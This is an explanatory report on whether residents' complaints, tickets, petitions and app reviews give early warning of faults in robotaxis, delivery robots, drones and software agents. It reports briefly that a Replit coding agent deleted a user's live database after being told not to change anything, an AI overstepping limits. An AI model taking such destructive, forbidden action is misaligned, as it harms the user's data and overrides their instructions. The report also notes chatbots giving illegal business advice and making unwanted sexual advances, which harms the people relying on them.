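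Crash reports dominate the table partly because companies have to send them to NHTSA, while nobody has to send it 311 records. Even crash reports can be late. *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (Condon, 2026) says NHTSA is investigating why Tesla apparently failed to report crashes promptly.

The "Prompted By" field lists only the immediate trigger for an investigation. For example, NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) omits San Francisco's reports about Cruise, and the "media report" from Atlanta was based on a bystander's video.

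The table also contains only failures that NHTSA decided to examine. None of the 11 cases is mainly about robotaxis obstructing fire crews, a problem San Francisco began reporting in 2022. In July 2026 the US Department of Transportation urged developers to fix it, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. To judge how well complaints warn of serious harm, one would also need to know how many clusters of complaints NHTSA never investigated, and how often the same fault later hurt someone.

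### Tesla's phantom braking

PE22002 is the only case in the table that began with owners' complaints alone. In November 2021, Tesla owners began telling NHTSA in growing numbers that their cars slowed suddenly on the highway with nothing in front of them, a fault that became known as phantom braking. NHTSA had 99 of these complaints by the end of the year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened an investigation covering about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars.

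A typical complainant described the car braking and losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Most drivers overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. The cars stayed in their lanes and didn't come to a complete stop.

NHTSA asked Tesla for data in May 2022 and again in July 2024. Tesla's records and the complaints to NHTSA totaled 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates. Only 1,182 people had complained to NHTSA, so the public file held less than 5% of the known reports. Neither source included a report of a crash or an injury. Some of the data fitted the timing of a design change in mid-2021, when Tesla stopped using radar and relied on cameras alone.

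Publicity contributed to the complaints, which rose around the time of an earlier recall, the opening of the investigation and related news stories. Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 that addressed the braking. Reports then fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring anything of Tesla. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) gives three reasons: the cars stayed in their lanes, the gap to the vehicle behind didn't shrink enough to cause a collision, and the demonstrated hazard was low. It adds that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

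The complaints weren't a false alarm about how the cars behaved, since Tesla changed its software to address the braking. The evidence that it was dangerous is much weaker. If each reported event had a probability p of causing a crash, and the events were independent, the chance of seeing no crashes would be:

(1 − p)^25,900

The probability of seeing no crashes falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3 ÷ 25,900, or one in 8,600. So the true risk per event was probably lower than that, provided the reports would have included any crash. They might have missed one if, for example, a driver behind a Tesla swerved into someone else and the Tesla's owner drove on unaware.

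NHTSA's answer was also late. It took more than four years, and by then hardly anyone was still complaining. The delay may have done drivers little harm, because Tesla released its first update in the month the case opened. If the braking had been causing crashes, four years would have been far too long. The complaints gave early warning of a trend, within months of the design change, but they couldn't show how serious the fault was.

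### From minor events to serious ones

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, made minor accidents a central concern of safety managers. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 similar ones cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. If robotaxis followed this pattern, a city that had recorded several hundred harmless incidents should expect a serious one, and fixing the causes of the harmless ones would prevent it.

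The ratio is unreliable. Fred Manuele pointed out in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that the records behind it are not available to check. The ratio also varies widely across NHTSA's own cases, even for what sounds like the same fault, a vehicle that brakes too hard or for no good reason. The figures for Daimler's trucks come from NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025).

| Vehicles | Events or reports | Crashes | Crashes or reports with injury |
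|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler trucks | 347 | 24 | 13 |
| Cruise robotaxis | 7,632 | 10 | 4 |
| Tesla cars | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |

About one in 14 of the truck reports involved a crash, and one involved a death. Yet Daimler said the vast majority of the false activations slowed the truck by only 5 mph, which is less than Tesla owners typically described. Truck drivers may not bother to report a brief slowdown that harms nobody. Cruise's total, by contrast, came from the cars' own data and included every hard braking event, justified or not. The ratio depends on both what people record and how dangerous the fault is, so an analyst can't take it from one system and apply it to another.

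Engineers who study accident precursors ask what else would have had to go wrong for a minor event to become a disaster. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now estimates how likely events like the one at Davis-Besse were to lead to core damage.

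A similar case occurred in October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo onto Highway 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It wasn't qualified to drive on freeways, so it stopped in the right lane just past the entrance ramp. Over about two minutes, four vehicles drove around it without trouble. Then an SUV pulled out to pass and collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of the truck's passengers complained of back pain.

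The Waymo was making the same mistake when the first four vehicles passed as when the fifth did. If each passing driver had a 1% chance of crashing (an invented figure), the chance of at least one crash would be about 5% after five vehicles and 63% after 100. A long stop on a fast road therefore deserves attention even if nobody has been hurt. In March 2026 a passenger in Miami wrote on Reddit that a Waymo had braked abruptly at the edge of its service area and blocked a highway ramp for 45 minutes. Other cars had to swerve, but none crashed.

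These cases also qualify NHTSA's finding that none of the Cruise stoppages it reviewed had led to a crash.

### When minor and serious events have different causes

Many serious accidents have little in common with the minor ones that managers count. In 2005 a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled with fuel, causing an explosion that killed 15 workers. Preventing slips and falls would not have stopped the tower from overfilling, but an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later found that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for a sign that its refineries were under control.

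Research on the link between minor and serious events has produced mixed results. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004), in *Accident Versus Near Miss Causation*, compared near misses on British railways with accidents that caused damage, injury or death. Only three of 21 types of cause differed significantly in how often they occurred, which supports the idea that near misses and accidents share causes. But Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, found that fatal accidents in Finnish construction tended to be more frequent when other accidents were less frequent. Workers may have reported fewer minor accidents in the worst years, and a fall in 311 complaints could likewise reflect less reporting rather than fewer problems.

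The closest evidence on driving comes from a study that put cameras and sensors in about 100 ordinary cars for a year. It recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, in which someone had to brake or swerve hard to avoid a collision. *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) found a strong relationship between how often the two occurred. But most of the crashes were minor, so the study provides little evidence about deaths and serious injuries. It also used sensors to record near-crashes, whereas a 311 file contains only those that someone chose to report.

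Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 72 of them, someone else ran into the Waymo, 48 times from behind. Complaints about Waymo's driving could hardly have predicted that another driver would fail to stop behind a Waymo at a red light. But when the Waymo may have contributed to the crash, it had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long, which many residents also complain about. The reviewers relied mainly on Waymo's own crash reports, so they may have missed some of its mistakes.

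Tesla's red-light case shows the same overlap more clearly. When NHTSA opened the case, 44 drivers had complained of traffic violations, according to *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025). TribLive reported that the case also covered 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and that in six of the reports a Tesla entered an intersection on red and then crashed. A car that runs a red light may or may not hit someone, depending largely on who is crossing. By December 2025 the agency had 62 complaints from drivers but still only 14 reports from Tesla, according to *Feds find more complaints of Tesla's FSD running red lights* (2025).

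The total number of complaints is a poor guide to serious harm because it combines reports of vehicles running red lights with complaints about noise. Reports of a single behaviour are a better guide if an analyst can describe how that behaviour would hurt someone.

### Low injury rates and rising complaints

By Waymo's count, its driverless cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo raised the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

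An outside assessment by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where Teoh works, had similar results. It found that driverless Waymos had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers between 2021 and 2024. The difference in all police-reportable crashes varied by city: 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The two assessments aren't fully independent, because both use crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives no crash rates for them. Waymo's low injury rates aren't evidence about Tesla, Zoox or Avride.

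Meanwhile, Austin's complaint log grew from 73 reports in December 2024 to 248 in the spring of 2026. By June, Waymo had driven about 21 million driverless miles there. Its published rates for the city imply about 11 injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 68 for human drivers. Complaints and the number of injuries avoided can both rise as mileage grows.

Complaints and injury rates also measure different things. A robotaxi that holds up a full bus may draw several complaints without adding to the injury rate. Cities don't keep a similar log of every lane that human drivers block, so nobody can say whether robotaxis are worse than human drivers about blocking lanes.

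Waymo's comparison omits some of the harm that residents worry about. It counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, to match police data on human drivers, and it leaves out freeways. Both limits would exclude the truck that fell from Highway 101. The comparison would also miss harm to a patient who waited longer for an ambulance.

A low average crash rate can also hide a dangerous fault. A fault that seriously injured someone once every 100 million miles would raise Waymo's rate of serious crashes from about 0.01 to 0.02 per million miles. The human rate is 0.21, so Waymo would still look about ten times safer than human drivers.

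## Nuisance complaints and systems other than robotaxis

On 28 July 2024, Waymo's cars began honking at each other in a San Francisco car park at Second and Harrison streets, where they waited between rides and recharged. The honking caused no injuries or damage, so the company had no crash to report. Residents of the flats next door heard it day and night. Sophia Tung, a software engineer who lived there, woke to it at about 5 a.m. From 5 August she streamed the car park online around the clock, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*.

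The company had recently added a feature that makes a car honk when another one reverses too close to it. A spokesperson said the feature worked well in the city, but Waymo "didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often in our own parking lots". Kothari (2024) published this explanation in *Self-Driving Waymos Keep Honking At Each Other* on 14 August, 17 days after the honking began. Each car was doing what Waymo had designed it to do, although the AI Incident Database's *Incident 794* calls the problem a purported glitch. The problem arose because many cars with the same feature shared a small space, which a test of one car would not have revealed. Tung had noticed that the honking got worse when the cars bunched up or queued back into the street, which would be useful to anyone trying to reproduce the problem.

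Waymo updated the software, but Tung's stream recorded more honking at 4 a.m. on a later Saturday. The following Monday, Waymo director Vishay Nihalani apologised on the stream. He said the company had now updated all the cars, according to Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*.

The stream was a better check on the repair than complaints would have been, because neighbours may stop complaining when they give up or buy earplugs. A quiet recording from cameras that run all night is good evidence that the cars were quiet. Waymo could have counted the honks in its own data, but it could not have learned from the count alone that people were trying to sleep next door.

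The incident database dates the honking to 13 August, but NBC Bay Area had already covered it on 10 August in *Waymo cars keep SF neighborhood awake* (Goard, 2024). Residents were therefore the first to report the problem, though they got a response through publicity rather than a city complaint line.

### Where the cars wait

In May 2026, Waymos began parking outside Chuck Hudson's house in Westchester, a Los Angeles neighbourhood near the airport. He estimated that they came six to 12 times a day, sometimes at 1 or 2 a.m., with headlights shining through his windows and reversing alarms sounding. His security camera filmed several of them competing for the same space.

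The parking was intentional. Waymo said its cars park between trips to reduce congestion, save energy and reach riders faster, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026). Hudson complained to the company and to his councilmember, Traci Park, and Waymo eventually stopped parking on his block. Nearby streets were still affected when the station reported the story in June, but Park said the practice broke city law and the company had agreed to stop it throughout Westchester.

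The complaints showed that software choosing a convenient kerb for each car could send car after car to the same house. Someone at the company has to decide which streets the fleet may use, because an engineer can't fix this by making the car drive better.

A company may also know about a nuisance for months but dispute how bad it is, so early complaints may not bring a prompt fix. In Santa Monica, people living beside two Waymo charging sites on Broadway complained of noise, lights and traffic for more than a year. In November 2025 the city demanded that Waymo close the sites between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., and the company sued, the Santa Monica Daily Press reported. Waymo argued that its changes had reduced the noise and light, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations*. On 27 July 2026 a court found that the city would probably win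 and ordered the overnight closure until trial, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026).

### Parking tickets

Parking officers write tickets as part of their job, so a city gets a dated record with an address even if no resident complains. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports, from SFMTA figures, 8,309 tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines totaling $957,008, or about $115 each. The fleet sizes below for 2025 and 2026 cover the whole Bay Area. The 2024 figure comes from Carscoops.

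| Period | Tickets | Tickets per week | Waymo cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 11 | Over 300 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 80 | Over 800 (August) |
| January to mid-July 2026 | 4,131 | About 145 | Over 1,200 |

The larger fleet can explain most of the rise in weekly tickets from 2025 to 2026. Fleet growth alone can't explain the rise from 2024 to 2025, because tickets grew sevenfold while the number of cars grew less than threefold. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, so each car may have been making more stops for passengers. Officers may also have become more inclined to ticket the cars. The city would need the number of pick-ups and drop-offs to choose between these explanations.

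The addresses where Waymo's cars were ticketed are more informative than the ticket totals. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) lists 577 tickets at 85 North Point Street, near the tourist attractions of Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at 150 Beach Street, two blocks away, and 288 on Drumm Street in the Financial District. These three places account for 15% of all the tickets. Herger argues that the cars were mostly stopping for passengers and that San Francisco has too few legal places to do so. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Waymo also said it gets most of its tickets after dropping someone off, sometimes where the only other options were a busy road or a spot too far away.

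That explanation fits a busy pick-up point better than it fits the 138 tickets Waymo received in 2024 for ignoring street-cleaning restrictions. Those cars seem to have been waiting for their next trip, although a ticket doesn't record whether a passenger was getting in or out. Waymo could check this in its own data. Whether most of the 577 tickets reflect a choice or a fault depends on whether the company knew about the restriction on North Point Street and kept sending cars there, or its map was missing the restriction.

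Austin's numbers are much smaller and harder to reconcile. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* reports that city records obtained by The Wall Street Journal list 83 Waymo parking tickets since 2024. Its breakdown of 64 for tow-away zones, 13 for unpaid meters and nine for double parking adds up to 86, and InsideEVs' figure of 63 for tow-away zones still makes the total too high. The city told Axios that Waymo had received only 20 parking citations between November 2024 and the end of May 2026 (*Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles*, 2026). For both counts to be right, the other 63 tickets would have to date from before that November or from the six weeks after May. More likely, the two counts come from different sets of records.

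The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* concludes from the 64 tickets that a software bug is making the whole fleet misjudge where it may stop. The tickets don't establish this, though it is possible. Austin issues about 210,000 parking tickets a year, and if a large share of them are for tow-away zones, Waymo's pattern may be ordinary. An empty robotaxi may also get tickets that a human driver can avoid by moving off when an officer approaches. An engineer would start by checking how long each of the 64 stops lasted and whether the software had classed the kerb as legal.

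A count of tickets also doesn't reflect how dangerous each violation was. Carscoops reported that in January 2025, police had a Waymo towed because it was partly blocking an active railway crossing. That incident deserves more attention than dozens of unpaid parking meters.

Cities file some traffic complaints under parking. A resident told Austin 311's *Parking Violation Enforcement* service that a Waymo had stopped in the right lane of Cesar Chavez Street and caused a huge jam, and said, "This happens often during rush hour." The request is classed as an idling vehicle. An analyst who looked only at the "Non-Emergency Vehicle Issues" option, where Austin asks people to report robotaxis, would miss it.

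### Delivery robots in Chicago

In Chicago, a resident's petition collected reports about delivery robots before the city added a 311 category for them in December 2025. Coco Robotics had started deliveries there in December 2024 and Serve Robotics in September 2025, under a city pilot programme. Josh Robertson started the petition to pause the programme in the summer of 2025 and later added an optional field for describing incidents. The field had received over 350 reports by 8 December, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025).

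Most early reports were about obstruction, such as robots that stopped in the middle of a pavement or crossing. A few were more serious. Anthony Jonas needed stitches after he turned a corner, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its visibility flag, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. The flag is meant to make the robot easier to see, so a designer would want to know that it had injured someone. The companies' permits require them to report injuries to the city.

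By 12 February 2026 the form had about 850 reports, for a fleet of 100 robots, according to WBEZ Chicago's *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026). It had passed 1,000 by early May. That is about 50 reports a week over the winter and, if the total had only just passed 1,000, fewer than 20 a week in the spring. The rate may have fallen because the robots improved or because snow had caused some of the winter's trouble. But the form belonged to a campaign against the robots, so the numbers may simply reflect the campaign's publicity.

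On 22 March a Serve delivery robot went through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town, and two days later a Coco robot hit another shelter in Lincoln Park, according to the GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*. Videos of both spread widely. Government Technology reported that the city confirmed the robots had struck the glass first and said it was in contact with both companies. The OECD's monitor has an entry dated 24 March, *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026).

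The form therefore had hundreds of reports, including some of collisions, before the news-based database had this entry. Those reports may not have given warning of the shelter crashes, because a robot that stops on a crossing has a different problem from one that drives into a transparent wall. An earlier report of a robot nudging a shop window would have been a much better warning than 100 reports of blocked pavements.

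Local politicians acted before the crashes, but in response to public opinion rather than any particular failure. In February, Alderman Daniel La Spata ruled out further expansion in the 1st Ward after 83.7% of respondents there strongly opposed it. The 311 category may not have added much, since the Chicago Office of Inspector General (2026) found that same month that no city body was responsible for using 311 data to improve services citywide.

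Passers-by have continued to reveal new failures. On 31 August 2026 a woman out running filmed several Coco robots blocking a Chicago pavement. Coco said a deployment error had made them reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Cruise's cars had bunched together in a similar way in Austin three years earlier.

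### Ten phone calls in Philadelphia

In April 2026 a delivery robot made by Avride bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind at a Philadelphia street corner. She said it kept coming at her "once or twice more". She had only a scratch, but the robot weighs about 150 pounds, and she worried about children and people with limited mobility.

*An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes a woman who needed about ten calls and half a day to report the collision. The representative at Uber, whose food orders the robot carried, did not seem to know the robots were in the city. Avride offered to report the collision to its insurer, although she didn't want to make a claim. The state's consumer protection bureau sent her to the parking authority, which doesn't regulate the robots, and 311 suggested a police report. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission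 referred the newspaper to NHTSA, which replied that a sidewalk robot is not a motor vehicle.

The right agency was Pennsylvania's transport department, PennDot, which has an email address for such complaints. Companies must also report incidents to PennDot within 24 hours, and Avride reported this one, the first in the state. PennDot therefore had a record of the incident, even though the resident could hardly get anyone to write it down. Her call may have helped by alerting Avride.

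Avride described "minor contact" during a turn that the robot had already begun, and said it had taken steps to make a repeat less likely. If the robot pushed forward again after touching her, as she described, it failed both to avoid her and to stop on contact. Avride's robots carry a QR code and a phone number, so passers-by can contact the company directly, but it doesn't publish how many complaints it gets.

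### Drones, bus cameras and Wuhan's robotaxis

Amazon began drone deliveries in College Station, Texas, in December 2022. People living near its depot complained about the noise, especially during take-off and landing. In July 2024 the mayor passed their concerns on to the Federal Aviation Administration, which was considering Amazon's request to increase its flights from 200 to 469 a day. CNBC reported that summer that Amazon was looking for another site. The complaints came well before any accident there, but drones are noisy even when they work normally, so complaints about noise could not have revealed the software fault that, according to Bloomberg, caused two crashes in the rain at Amazon's test site in Oregon later that year.

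Automated traffic cameras are a more promising case. New York's buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles blocking bus lanes and stops, and software picks out the likely violations. In 2024, drivers disputed tickets they had received while legally parked. In November of that year, NBC New York reported that the system had produced about 3,800 mistaken tickets, about 870 of them for legally parked vehicles. The drivers noticed the errors because each had received a photograph with a time and place. They also had a financial reason to object and knew where to send the objection. Few people who see a robotaxi cause a problem have all of these advantages. A count of disputes would still miss drivers who paid without objecting.

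By July 2024, residents of Wuhan, China, had posted more than 300 complaints about Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, on the city government's online message board, according to Chinese press reports. Many described cars that stopped at green lights or held up traffic. That month an Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian who, Baidu said, was crossing against the light. The complaints came before the crash, but they probably described a different kind of failure, so they are better evidence about congestion than about crash risk.

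### Complaints about software agents

A software agent that writes code or answers customers' questions doesn't operate on public streets, so passers-by can't see it fail, and there is no equivalent of 311 for complaints about it. Usually only the user can report a failure.

That may be enough if the failure is obvious. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin wrote on X that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything. He could see that the data was gone, and he knew whose agent had deleted it. Replit's chief executive apologised within days and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

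Many software failures are harder to notice. In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer questions about business rules. The following March, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, both of which are illegal. Reporters found the errors by asking questions they already knew the answers to. A restaurant owner who believed the chatbot would have had no reason to complain about it, and a waiter who lost his tips would have blamed the owner.

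App reviews are probably the closest thing to a public complaint log, because they are dated and name a product. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) examined 35,105 negative reviews of the companion chatbot Replika and identified 800 relevant cases, many about unwanted sexual advances. Italy's data protection authority mentioned users' app store comments about inappropriate sexual content when it restricted Replika in February 2023.

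Reviews are much less useful for errors that users don't recognise. In *"My AI is Lying to Me"*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025) searched three million reviews of 90 AI apps for reports of hallucinations, meaning false or invented output. Even among reviews flagged as relevant to AI errors, only about 1.75% seemed to describe a hallucination. People may receive hallucinations far more often than they complain of them, since someone who is pleased with an invented answer may leave a positive review.

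It can also be unclear which company is responsible. Many apps run on a model that another company developed, so a reviewer may blame the app for a fault in the model. If ten apps use that model, complaints about the fault are scattered over ten review pages, and the model's developer may see none of them. Reviewers also seldom state the model's version.

Official complaint systems weren't built to find patterns in complaints about automated systems. US bank customers can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose 2023 report *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* described people who could not get past a chatbot to reach a human. But the bureau sorts complaints by financial product and issue, so an analyst has to search the text to find the ones about chatbots.

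People who never chose to use an agent are in the weakest position to report problems with it. Suppose an agent sends the same false invoice to 500 small firms. Each firm sees a single odd email and can't tell whether a person or a program wrote it, or which company's software was involved. A label in the email identifying the agent and its operator, with an address for complaints, would do roughly what the QR code on Avride's robots does for pedestrians.

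## Getting reports to developers and regulators

A Texas city can collect complaints about robotaxis, but state law bars it from regulating the vehicles. SB 2807, passed in 2025, gives that power to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. The department authorises driverless operators, sets safety standards, and can investigate a company or suspend its authorisation, according to the City of Austin. Austin's staff send reports of dangerous incidents to the company concerned. The city says it also works with the department but does not describe a routine process for sending it complaints, so the department may never see them.

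Reporting a problem directly to the company is often the quickest way to get it fixed, because only the company can change the software. This works less well when the company disagrees. Austin's school district had 19 violations on video when it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at school times, but Waymo could refuse.

### What California's regulators can do

San Francisco has little more authority than Austin. It can ticket a badly parked robotaxi, but the state decides how many may operate and where, so the city sends its evidence to state agencies. Some of its filings do more than list incidents. In *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency warned the Public Utilities Commission about robotaxis built without human controls. Police and firefighters have moved many stalled cars by getting in and driving them, which they couldn't do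 with these. The agency asked regulators to consider how a fleet of them would affect the streets after an earthquake. It based this warning on problems with cars that have steering wheels, so it could raise the risk before the new kind blocked a fire engine.

Until April 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. When Cruise's cars were blocking streets in August 2023, the DMV instead got the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. The DMV can now order such a cut. It can also limit the hours, areas, road types or weather in which the cars drive, or require a person on board, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data showing that it has dealt with the problem.

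Complaints are more useful when officials can impose milder restrictions than a shutdown. An official who can only shut a company down will want strong evidence first, and a cluster of complaints is seldom strong enough. But it may be enough to justify keeping the company's cars off one kind of road for a month.

The DMV used the new powers on Waymo in November 2026. On 10 November, a driver filmed a Waymo on Interstate 280 trying to pass Highway Patrol cars during a traffic break, in which officers hold back all the lanes behind them. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported the incident on 11 November, and the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways the same day. The department cited this incident and one in which three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).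 The video may not have been decisive, because the officers had seen the car themselves and Waymo had already had 11 closed-lane incidents since 1 October. By the end of the month, the company had recalled all 4,488 of its cars over closed lanes and police hand signals, as Rivers reported. Waymo could continue its ordinary city rides throughout.

### Notices from police officers

AB 1777, a 2024 California law, created the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance." An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can leave the notice with the car's registration papers, hand it to an employee who comes to the scene, or send it to the company. The company must forward it to the California DMV within 72 hours of receipt, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the driving was dangerous and asked for priority review. According to the DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance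 Reporting Requirements* (2026), a company that misses the deadline may lose its permit.

A notice lists the licence plate, time, location and alleged violation, and confirms that the automated system was driving. An engineer could use these details to find the event in minutes. The DMV can also ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

The DMV relies on the company to hand over the notice. As the California Assembly Transportation Committee points out, police don't have to send the department a copy, and it isn't clear how they could check that the notice arrived. A notice left in an empty car might also go unnoticed by the company for some time. Officers could solve both problems by sending the DMV a copy.

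The law sets no fine for the violation itself. A DMV spokesman told the Miami Herald that the department will review each notice, investigate if necessary and decide what the company must fix. This could do more than a fine would, given that Waymo kept passing school buses in Austin while paying the tickets. But it depends on someone at the DMV recognizing when several notices describe the same fault. The department doesn't appear to have published how many notices officers have issued since July, so it's too early to judge the scheme.

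California also plans to fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The bill SB 1246 sets the same threshold, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office. The threshold is high enough that the Cruise car that held up a San Francisco fire crew for 17 minutes in July 2023 would not have led to a fine, though the disabled Waymo that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes in the 2025 power cut probably would have. The bill would also make companies tell cities the location and condition of their cars during a system-wide failure, which may be more useful for early warning.

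### Questions from federal investigators

NHTSA can demand records that cities and journalists can't get. After a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, NHTSA investigators asked the company to count related complaints from the previous three years. They wanted separate totals for consumers, for witnesses and bystanders, and for citations and letters from school districts, local authorities and police. For each item, they asked for the dates of the event and the report, the coordinates, the software version, and the time of any request for remote help. They also asked how often each car had driven through a school zone, which would measure exposure.

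As in 2024, NHTSA asked Waymo how it had first learned of each incident. Waymo has replied, but the public version of its reply omits the answers.

NHTSA asked these questions in an investigation it opened only after a crash. If bystanders had been telling Waymo for two years that its cars drove too fast near schools, the agency would not have known. NHTSA could request the same totals every quarter without opening an investigation.

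### Journalists who merge the records

In June, CNN (2026) analysed public records from several cities, including calls for service, police reports and council meetings, and found hundreds of incidents in which Waymos had mishandled everyday situations. One drove on the wrong side of the road in Austin, and another drove onto light rail tracks in Phoenix with a passenger inside. A resident of either city could have known about the local incident but would have had little chance of learning that cars elsewhere were making similar mistakes.

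SFist (2026) reports that CNN also found a lawsuit by a cyclist who says she suffered brain and spinal injuries when she collided with Waymos blocking a bike lane. If she is right, an everyday obstruction led to a serious injury.

Waymo had already acted on some of the faults that CNN's investigation described. It had recalled its cars over flooded roads and stopped its freeway rides because of construction zones. CNN also could not say how common the incidents were. Waymo replied that they were a tiny fraction of its rides, which number more than half a million a week. That is surely true of the incidents CNN found, but federal and state rules don't require the company to track every near miss, so the full number is unknown. Arizona legislators proposed a law requiring companies to report near misses, but it failed.

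An investigation like this also takes a lot of work and happens once. A fault that appeared in July would not be covered until another newsroom took an interest.

### A shared system

Cities could do this merging continuously if they all recorded events the same way and companies had to answer. No such system exists for robotaxis, although most of its parts do. The first part is a short record that every city would fill in for each report. The right-hand column contains an invented example from a cyclist in San Francisco.

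| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the event began and, separately, when the person reported it | Tuesday 8:10; reported 8:42 |
| Place | A pin on a map, with the lane and direction | Folsom Street, right lane, eastbound |
| Operator | The company, plus the plate or car number if visible | Company named; plate visible in photo |
| Behaviour | One or two items from a common list | Entered a closed lane |
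| Duration | Minutes, "still there" or "unknown" | About 4 minutes |
| Reporter | Resident, passenger, bus driver, police, fire crew, other staff or camera | Resident |
| Evidence | Photo, video or none | Photo |

The complaint form should let residents answer "unknown" to every question except what the car did and roughly when and where it happened. It shouldn't ask why the car did it, because residents can't know.

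The common list needs about 15 behaviours, few enough for a 311 agent to learn, and should reuse the state's wording where possible. When a stalled autonomous car in California needs a human driver to move it, the company must now tell the DMV whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene, stopped on rail tracks, or stalled at the same time as others in its fleet. If the city used the same categories, an analyst could compare the city's reports with the company's.

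Each behaviour also needs a threshold, which is the number of events that makes someone investigate. It should be low for behaviours that are dangerous and easy to recognise:

| Behaviour | When to investigate |
|---|---|
| Touched a person, passed a stopped school bus, entered a closed lane or emergency scene, stopped on rail tracks | After one event |
| Ran a red light, drove on the wrong side, ignored an officer, failed to yield to a pedestrian | After three events in 90 days, or one with video |
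| Stopped in a lane, blocked a bus | When the number rises unusually for the miles driven |
| Parked illegally, disturbed residents with noise or lights | After five events at one address in a month |

These numbers are guesses. After a year, a city would know how many of its reviews found a fault and could adjust the numbers.

Next, staff merge duplicate reports, and they should expect many. The IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of redundant records even from the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA under detailed rules.

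The city then sends the event to the company, which looks for it in its logs. This is easier than it may sound. Suppose 600 robotaxis are driving around San Francisco's 47 square miles at an average of 12 miles an hour. In half an hour each covers six miles. If we count everything within 100 yards on either side, it passes through about 0.7 square miles. So the number of cars that come within 100 yards of a given spot in that half hour is roughly:

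600 × 0.7 ÷ 47 ≈ 9

A company would have more cars near an incident downtown, but only one of them is likely to have driven between traffic cones, so even a vague report can be enough for the company to identify the car.

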